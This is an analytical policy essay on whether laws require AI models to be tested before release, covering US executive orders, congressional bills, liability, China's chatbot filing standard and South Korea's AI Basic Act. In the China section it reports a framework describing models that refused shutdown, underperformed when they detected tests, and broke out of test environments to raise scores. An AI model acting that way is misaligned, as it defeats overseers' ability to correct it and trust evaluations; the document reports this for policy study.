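
The government can demand things as a customer that it has no power to demand as a regulator. The Office of Management and Budget sets management rules for federal agencies. Its memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 directed agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency that cannot examine the model directly may send questions to the service and study the answers, or have the vendor run the agency's test data.

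This duty applies before deployment, but it binds the agency and concerns the agency's own use. A benefits office would check whether the model misjudges claims, but like the housing office under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, it would have no reason to ask about pathogens. A July 2025 order does set terms for the models themselves, allowing agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. A vendor could meet these terms with a model that nobody had tested for dangerous capabilities.

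The government could add such tests to its contracts. The President may set purchasing policy to promote economy and efficiency, and a buyer can reasonably ask for evidence that a product is secure. A vendor that falsely certified its tests would risk triple damages under the False Claims Act, a far better deterrent than the penalties in section 705. The President's authority becomes doubtful if a contract requires the company to test every model it sells, including those the government doesn't buy. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Atlanta upheld an order blocking a rule requiring contractors to have their workers vaccinated, because it found that the purchasing statute probably did not authorise the rule. A general testing rule for contractors would invite a similar challenge.

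A developer that does not want federal contracts can ignore all of this, although few large ones seem likely to. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies outside the government's voluntary testing programme may find it harder to win contracts. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) adds that standards from that programme could later become purchasing requirements.

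### The voluntary programme

The agreements between developers and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, come closest to regular pre-deployment evaluation by the government. Five large developers have signed them, but no statute requires a company to sign or prohibits it from withdrawing. A Lawfare discussion with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, covers why the executive branch lacks clear authority to make vetting compulsory and how CAISI might run a voluntary version.

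Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a second programme on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can then offer the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter. The president postponed signing it in May over concerns about competition with China.

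The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would not qualify. The 30 days are a maximum, and the order gives the government no power to extend them or to stop a release when they end. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

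Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026)). It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models it covers or what a developer has to show during the 30 days.

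The third voluntary instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI), which Trump signed on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the controls work, an outside auditor should assess them, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole process. Monitoring capabilities during training would involve something like a capability evaluation, but none of the four layers requires companies to wait for the result before releasing a model.

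The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

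Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no regulatory requirements, but it may have some legal effect. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, so the Federal Trade Commission could argue that a company misled its customers by promising controls that it never built. The commission would have to show that the promise mattered to those customers. It would be enforcing the company's honesty, much as California does under SB 53, and could not order a test on that basis alone.

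### Is approval before release already the rule?

Several events support the view of Hashim, Irwin and Ford that the administration already approves models before release. On the day he withdrew the controls, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI permission for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

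The Center for American Progress describes this as licensing that is "voluntary" in name only, and argues that the June directive contradicted the order issued ten days earlier. The directive plainly contradicted the order as policy, but the two can be legally consistent because section 3(c) only prevents officials from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power. Section 5 preserves any authority other laws give agencies, and Lutnick relied on export law.

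Hashim, Irwin and Ford are right about how the government handled Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but no document makes approval a general legal requirement. The 12 June directive was binding for the 18 days it lasted. OpenAI's delay followed a request, which the company had good reason to grant after seeing what happened to its rival. Under the June order, the CAISI agreements and the accord, the developer decides whether to release a model.

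The one advantage of an informal approval system over a statute is speed. Commerce officials restricted two models within days of their launch and settled the matter in under three weeks. But it is a poor way to require evaluations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. Developers can't design tests to meet a standard they don't know, and outsiders can't tell whether officials applied the same standard to a rival. Anthropic itself supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but wants that power set out in a statute, with a transparent process based on technical facts. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also favours legislation, because the next administration can easily undo an executive measure.

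For now, a developer that released a powerful model without offering the government the 30 days would not violate the June order. But the Commerce Department could respond the same day with a letter like the one Anthropic received, and the developer would have to comply or go to court over a question no judge has yet decided.

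## Bills in Congress that would require testing before release

The Commerce Department had to deal with Fable 5 by letter because Congress had never passed a statute on releasing AI models. Members have drafted several such bills since September 2025, but none had become law by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

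The bills differ most in what happens after a test. Some mainly require the developer to publish its results. Others let the government stop a dangerous model, and the strictest make it illegal to release a model without the government's involvement.

| Proposal | Regulator | Before release | If the model looks dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | CAISI | Developer reports on safety | An attorney general can go to court |
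| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Commerce Department | Developer publishes a report, at the latest on release | Commerce secretary can suspend the model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent verifiers evaluate models | Government can block the model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, December 2026) | Commerce Department, through CAISI | Government evaluators test the model | Commerce secretary can block release |
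| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Energy Department | Developer takes part in federal testing | Energy Department reports the risks |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Developer obtains approval | Regulator can refuse approval |

### Reporting the results

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its rules on frontier models resemble the state laws but carry much larger penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Independent verification organisations, private bodies that judge whether a developer keeps risk acceptably low, would also have to check the most powerful models. CAISI would define what level of risk is acceptable. If a verifier found a product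 too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could go to court, according to Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced its core provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

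The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every developer of a frontier model to publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report would have to cover each catastrophic risk assessment the developer conducted under its safety framework, and the results. As under California's SB 53, a developer whose framework calls for no assessments would have none to report.

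But the bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the Under Secretary could very likely use them to require a capability evaluation before every release. Large developers would have to publish a framework within a year of enactment. Breaking these rules would cost up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. The US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in, could also ask a court to order compliance, a remedy that SB 53's enforcement clause doesn't include.

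The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier, starting a year after the first verifier with spare capacity gets its licence. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and would report at least every six months. These reports would not have to coincide with a release, so a developer could release a new model between two of them. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a substantial modification, but would need to learn of it in time.

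Under the bill's strictest precondition, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts rather than testing. Operating without one carries a penalty of $10,000 a day.

### Powers to block a model

Section 8 of the original FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary use a two-stage procedure to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

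The secretary starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary finds there is no time. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

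The secretary can then issue a final order, but must give a written finding with reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it by making a new finding. The developer may challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it. Violating either kind of order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation is wilful.

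The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk more loosely than the phrase suggests, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and it defines a catastrophic risk much as the state laws do. The government could argue that a risk is "present" today even if the harm is years away. A developer would answer that "imminent" must add something to "catastrophic risk", and a court would find little in the text to help it decide between the two readings.

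Courts also cannot review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional claims. If the secretary had used a provisional order against Fable 5 instead of an export letter, the 18-day episode would have ended before a court could review whether the evidence supported the order.

Section 8 of the bill would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An export letter issued on that ground would be unenforceable. The government could still argue that a letter concerned foreign spying, which the bill does not count as a catastrophic risk in itself.

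The power to block a model is of little use if the official who holds it learns about the model too late. The FRONTIER Act would provide some warning. Large developers would send the Under Secretary a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months, and a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. But the release report can arrive on launch day, and if the developer has already published the weights, an order can't recall them.

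The bill also does little to set up the office that would read these reports. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues this point. The bill establishes the Under Secretary's post in a definition, and the only fees it provides for are meant to cover the cost of registering developers.

Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Hashim and colleagues, the new version keeps the independent verifiers and the power to block, contains no binding federal safety standards, and no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally signed on to it, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

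Other members have proposed emergency powers with few testing requirements. A bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This power could limit the damage from a model that is already causing harm, but it would not reveal beforehand what the model can do.

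In September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to models. The June executive order allows a maximum of 30 days. An access period can control a model's release only if the developer must wait for it to end and someone can act on the testers' findings.

### The SAFE AI Act and its 18-month delay

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act stronger than the other two main proposals now before Congress, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act.

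The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. That threshold appears lower than the FRONTIER Act's, which is imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors promised civil penalties and due process for developers but did not give penalty amounts or describe how developers could appeal (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

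CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could impose such limits without any test result, so this goes well beyond making release depend on testing.

The secretary's emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in the summer of 2027, the main testing duties would begin around the end of 2028. Eighteen months before the draft appeared, no US state had enacted a frontier AI law and Mythos Preview did not exist.

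Some delay is defensible because CAISI would have to write standards and compete with the companies to hire evaluators. Many of the testing methods also do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made this point about the severe-risk evaluations, comparable reports and audits in OpenAI's proposals for a federal framework.

But those reasons don't apply equally to every part of the bill. Developers already test their own models, so Congress could require them to run capability evaluations and give CAISI the results from the first day. The government's own tests could be phased in later. Early reporting would also make the emergency power more useful, because the secretary would otherwise have to rely on what companies share voluntarily until the government's tests begin, and a company with an alarming result would have a good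 reason to share less.

### Making release depend on federal testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers above a compute threshold to join an Energy Department testing programme, including classified tests and red-teaming. The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the programme.

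The bill requires developers to participate in the programme and to hand over materials such as code and model weights on request. ObjectSecurity, a software company, describes a ban on release unless the developer complies with the programme's obligations, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) instead describes a ban on release until the system meets safety criteria. ObjectSecurity's account is closer to the bill's text. On that reading, a developer that cooperates fully may still release its model even if it gets a terrible result.

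The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) makes more sense as a way to gather evidence for a later law. Its stated purpose is to provide Congress with "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for federal oversight. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing or a new agency. The weakness of this approach is that the government could find a danger before it has the power to act on it. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test and creates no special appeal process, so a developer facing an unreasonable demand would have to rely on the general law for suing federal agencies.

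Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go straight to licensing, with independent verification organisations carrying out the evaluations. Schiff had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026) that independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising ideas and needed legislation to support them.

If the regulator does nothing, a model that meets the standards can be released under SAFE but not under MONITOR. An approval system therefore needs a firm deadline for decisions, and Congress would have to choose what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would reward a developer for submitting a huge application in a busy month, while automatic refusal would let an agency block a model without giving reasons. Letting the developer ask a court to order a decision is probably the best compromise, although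 a small company may not have time for a court case.

### The duty of care in the Senate draft

In September a bipartisan group of senators was negotiating a different kind of bill, which would have imposed a duty of care and created powers to demand proof of reasonable steps and to block unsafe models. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected it to be introduced as early as the following week, but Hashim and colleagues did not list it among the serious proposals of early December.

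A duty of care requires a company to take the precautions that a reasonable company would take in its position. American lawyers often explain this with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the probability of the loss that the precaution would have prevented. Suppose that a full set of biological evaluations costs $5 million and the harm at stake is $1 billion. Skipping the tests is then negligent if they had better than a 1 in 200 chance of preventing the harm.

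The formula favours testing because tests cost much less than a catastrophe. But it is hard to apply, since nobody knows P for a new model and the main way to estimate it is to run the test that the developer skipped.

The duty in the Senate draft would come close to a testing rule, because the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable steps without waiting for an accident. What the duty requires would be decided case by case, which suits a young science but would leave a careful company unsure whether it has done enough.

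### Can liability replace a testing rule?

Some people would leave the matter to lawsuits. A developer that has to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to choose the most useful tests, and it knows the model better than any official. Nobody has to update a regulation when the science changes. The developer's insurer may also insist on tests. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that one House Democrat has drafted legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

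Liability works reasonably well for moderate, traceable harms. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The July intrusion into Hugging Face seems to fit, since both the agent and the company it damaged can be identified.

Liability works much less well for the harms that motivate capability evaluations. A pandemic could cost far more than any developer owns, and a company that can lose only what it has will take too little care to prevent larger losses. Victims of an attack would have to show that the attacker learned something essential from the model. The developer would reply that the attacker's crime, not its software, caused the deaths. If the victims claimed that the developer should have run a test, they would also have to show that the test would have revealed the danger and that the company would then have acted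 differently.

Liability can discourage testing. If a company finds a dangerous capability and releases the model anyway, its test results are strong evidence against it, while a company that never tested can plead ignorance. Courts can treat the failure to test as negligent, but a company's lawyers may still prefer defending against that claim to explaining a damaging document. A statutory duty to test removes the option of not looking. For catastrophic harms, liability is therefore a poor substitute for a testing rule but a useful addition to one, because it gives developers a reason to respond properly to a bad result.

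### What companies and campaigners want

As the first section described, OpenAI's September request for mandatory national rules included a requirement that models pass evaluations before deployment. A large developer that already tests its models has good reasons to want this, because it would bind competitors that test less and a predictable statute might well be less disruptive than another surprise like the delay to GPT-5.6.

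Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises from Politico's reporting. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. Anthropic called these "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June.

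Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. The criticism has some force, because the Commerce Department can now at least try an export letter, whereas under a narrow exclusive standard it would have to wait until the danger was imminent. A company that has received such a letter may reasonably want a clear standard, but it also benefits commercially if that standard is narrow.

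Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. Of the three proposals under discussion in December, SAFE matches these demands most closely.

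### Objections to a federal gate

Developers object most readily to the delay. While a model waits for approval, hospitals and software companies can't use it, and a Chinese competitor may catch up. The delay can also reduce safety, because the same skills that worry cyber evaluators help defenders repair their systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman announced the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 as "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress.

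The recent delays have been short, however. OpenAI received permission for a broad launch 12 days after the restricted one. Evaluators can also start during training, so much of their work is finished by the time the developer is ready to release. Long queues are a more serious worry than long tests, and their length depends mainly on whether Congress funds enough staff. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for compulsory vetting through either CAISI or private verifiers. Private verifiers could add capacity faster than a government agency, but checking them would also take staff.

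Another concern is regulatory capture, in which the largest developers shape the rules to suit themselves. An expensive licensing process is a minor cost for a company with billions in revenue but may keep a newcomer out. S. 5616, a bill in the previous U.S. Congress, already stated that new requirements should not bar new entrants.

Drafters can limit the problem by placing the heaviest duties on the largest companies. The original FRONTIER Act requires only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to use a licensed verifier. This protects small firms, but it would also let a small firm release a very dangerous model with only a report. Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. The industry's support for regulation is less reassuring than it sounds, because a test that every large developer already passes protects those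 developers from criticism as well as competition.

Political misuse is the hardest objection to answer. An official who can block a model can punish a company for its politics or demand changes to what the model says about the President. The administration has already restricted models without publishing its standard. In August, Sen. Gillibrand's office sent the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which asked the administration which legal authorities it meant to use, which officials made the decisions, and what role independent experts could play.

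Supporters of a statute can reply that the power already exists in practice and that a law would restrain it. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would require the secretary to give written reasons for a final order, justify a provisional one at a hearing if the developer asked for it, and notify Congress of either within three days. These requirements would improve on the June letter. But the hearing officer would work for the secretary, and a provisional order could keep a model off the market for weeks during the most valuable part of its commercial life. Allowing a court to review provisional orders within a few days would answer much of the objection and still let the secretary act quickly.

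### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors of FRONTIER and MONITOR will have to reintroduce them. SAFE is still a draft. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is well placed to lead it. She has published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, which she could use as a starting point instead of the House bills.

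A Democratic majority will not be enough to enact a testing requirement, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Some Republicans are interested in strict rules. Hawley has sponsored a testing bill, and Senator John Kennedy announced a "kill switch" bill in September. That same month, however, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators thought none of the pending AI bills was moving.

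State law may be the hardest part of a bargain to settle. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws before Trahan agreed. None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws. That makes them easier for Democrats and the campaign groups to support, but it leaves out what Obernolte wanted most from a federal bill.

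The President's position is also uncertain. He has accepted informal approval of new models and signed a voluntary accord with their developers, so he may not object to testing itself. But he might prefer to keep the informal power, which his officials can use as they like. A statute like the original FRONTIER Act would replace it with a power that requires evidence, deadlines and a judge.

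## Security assessment in China and safety duties in South Korea

China requires companies to go through a government review before they open a chatbot to the public, which is similar to the pre-release approval that the US Congress is still debating. But the review mainly checks whether the chatbot produces prohibited content. South Korea has a much broader duty that covers the risks of the most powerful systems in general, but companies can release these systems without waiting for approval.

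### Which Chinese services need a filing

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. Article 2 covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. It excludes companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering these services.

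Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment under existing state rules and file their algorithms with the regulator. Rules from 2018 define this category to include chat rooms, public accounts and any other service that gives people a channel for expressing opinions. In practice, regulators treat most public chatbots as covered.

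Article 17 does not say that the assessment or the filing must happen before launch. A draft of April 2023 did, and it applied to every public service. The 2018 rules partly fill this gap by requiring a company to submit its assessment report before a new service goes online. The algorithm rules allow a company to file up to ten working days after launch. The written rules therefore support requiring an assessment before release, but they give little support for a duty to wait for approval.

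The duty to wait for approval before public release comes from administrative practice. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs a separate filing procedure for generative AI, and companies wait for it to finish before they launch. Baidu tested its Ernie Bot with invited users for months and opened it to everyone on 31 August 2023, once it had approval. The word "filing" may be deliberate, because under Chinese law a ministry's own rules cannot create a licence. At national level, normally only legislation or the State Council, China's cabinet, can do that.

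### What the provider has to test

The tests are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft it. Its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended rather than compulsory. But according to its introduction, it supports the filing process, so a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it.

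The company first builds three banks of questions, which it should update at least once a month. Testers then draw random samples from them.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
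| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Testers check the first sample by hand and a sample of at least 1,000 with keywords or classification software. The third bank includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse all sensitive questions.

Nearly all of the 31 risks are types of content. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and harmful false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical advice. The list does not mention biological weapons, hacking or loss of human control.

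A diligent company could still test for some of these dangers, since instructions for making a nerve agent probably count as "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". But the pass marks are far too lenient for that purpose. If a company put 50 weapons questions in a bank of 2,000, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 25. A model that answered all 25 in full and made no other mistakes would score 97.5% and pass. The refusal test is only slightly stricter. With 20 weapons questions in a bank of 500, a sample of 300 would contain about 12, and a model that answered all 12 but refused the rest would still pass with a refusal rate of 96%.

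No one measures whether the instructions would work, either. Under the standard, testers assess the model's output before any other processing, so a company gets no credit for a filter that catches bad answers afterwards. But they test the ordinary model, which has been trained to refuse, and no determined attacker tries to get around its refusals, so the exercise is only a light misuse evaluation.

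AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* reproduces an earlier version of the standard, from February 2024, which urged providers to watch for AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. That version set no test for any of these risks, and the final standard omits the warning.

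### Who reviews the file

The company sends the provincial office of the CAC a file containing its own assessment report, the test questions and the list of blocked keywords. Under the standard, this list should have at least 10,000 entries. Provincial officials review the file and can question the chatbot themselves. They then pass the file to the central CAC, which makes the final decision. The process commonly takes months. A company that builds a product on a model that has already completed this process normally needs only a simpler local registration.

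Under the standard, a company should repeat its in-house assessment after approval whenever it makes an important update. Article 19 of the Measures allows officials to inspect a service and require its provider to explain its training data and algorithms. They can order the provider to suspend the service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. Under Article 20, the CAC can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. A company whose business depends on a public chatbot would probably fear suspension more than the $1 million penalty in California's SB 53.

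The public learns little from the process. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had published safety results that could be matched to the model, and only nine of those had them by launch. The companies may have tested many of the others privately. The number of releases suggests that mandatory assessment before release need not stop an industry from releasing models, although running a few thousand questions about content takes much less time than a serious biology evaluation.

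The filing requirement also has a large gap. The Measures regulate services, which the standard describes as reaching users through interactive or programmable interfaces. A company that publishes its model's weights for download and offers no public service in China arguably needs no filing. Most large Chinese developers also run a chatbot that needs one, but Article 17 does not require them to wait for the chatbot's approval before publishing the weights.

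### Newer standards and frameworks

Chinese regulators have written much more about catastrophic risks since 2025, but they have not yet made testing for them mandatory. The main documents come from TC260, the standards committee that also manages the 2025 standard. In its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, the committee warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. One remedy it proposed, keeping sensitive material out of the training data, does not involve testing the model. The framework is not binding, but it could preview future standards and possibly regulations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

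TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, is more explicit. It describes models that refused to shut down, lowered their performance when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real external systems to get a better score. It adds that such behaviour casts doubt on the validity of safety evaluations. A regulator that accepts this is unlikely to consider a test of 1,000 questions about content sufficient.

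The new version does not bind companies either. In an interview in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described it as a non-compulsory ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. It could still matter a good deal because the filing system runs on official discretion. A provincial official could ask a company what it has done about hacking and delay its filing until the answer is satisfactory. There is no public evidence that officials do this routinely, and companies would find it hard to prepare for an unwritten demand.

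The legislature has done less, adding a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, that promises support for research and better risk monitoring but creates no testing duty for developers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* treats the clause as a sign of continued policy attention. A comprehensive AI law exists only as drafts by academics. Zhou Hui, who led one of those drafts, wants the State Council to have the power to suspend the development or deployment of extremely dangerous systems, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive law now.

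Two other projects might eventually supply the missing tests. In July, Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reported that the authorities had begun building a state-led benchmark, though the concerns it mentioned were data leaks and hallucinations (false statements a model makes up). In November, officials announced plans for safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, but AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found neither a text nor a timetable in the press reports.

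China has the technical ability to test for misuse. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. Concordia AI reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that the academy rated two of the models high-risk. The models were already public, so the results could not affect their release. The academy also observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

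DeepSeek published a policy around the start of December 2026 that sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). The policy remains voluntary in China, which has no equivalent of the rule in California's SB 53 that can require a large developer to follow such a policy.

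### Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, translated by CSET as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), took effect with its enforcement decree on 22 January 2026. It also applies to foreign companies whose AI affects the Korean market or users in Korea (Future of Privacy Forum, *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*).

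Under the safety duty in Article 32, an "AI business operator" must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI lifecycle for systems above a compute level set by decree. It must also set up a risk-management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The minister must publish a notice explaining how to fulfil these duties.

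The decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as in the US state laws. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* shows that the draft added further criteria, so compute alone would not be enough for a model to qualify. Few models qualify, and Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* described them as "a very limited set of advanced models".

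The wording applies regardless of a system's intended purpose, and "risks" is broad enough to include weapons and loss of control. Of the four conditions set out earlier for reading a risk duty as a testing duty, timing is the most problematic. But a lifecycle starts before release, and the duty to mitigate risks also suggests that the obligation applies before release, as it does in Article 55 of the EU AI Act. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, advises companies to assess their compliance before launch.

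A developer could answer that Article 32 sets no deadline, while Article 35 does. Article 35 says companies must make efforts to assess how high-impact AI, such as AI used in public services or student assessment, affects fundamental rights before they offer it in a product or service. The Act also defines a developer as someone who develops AI *and provides it*, so a company with an unreleased model might claim it has no duties yet, much as a developer could under the EU AI Act.

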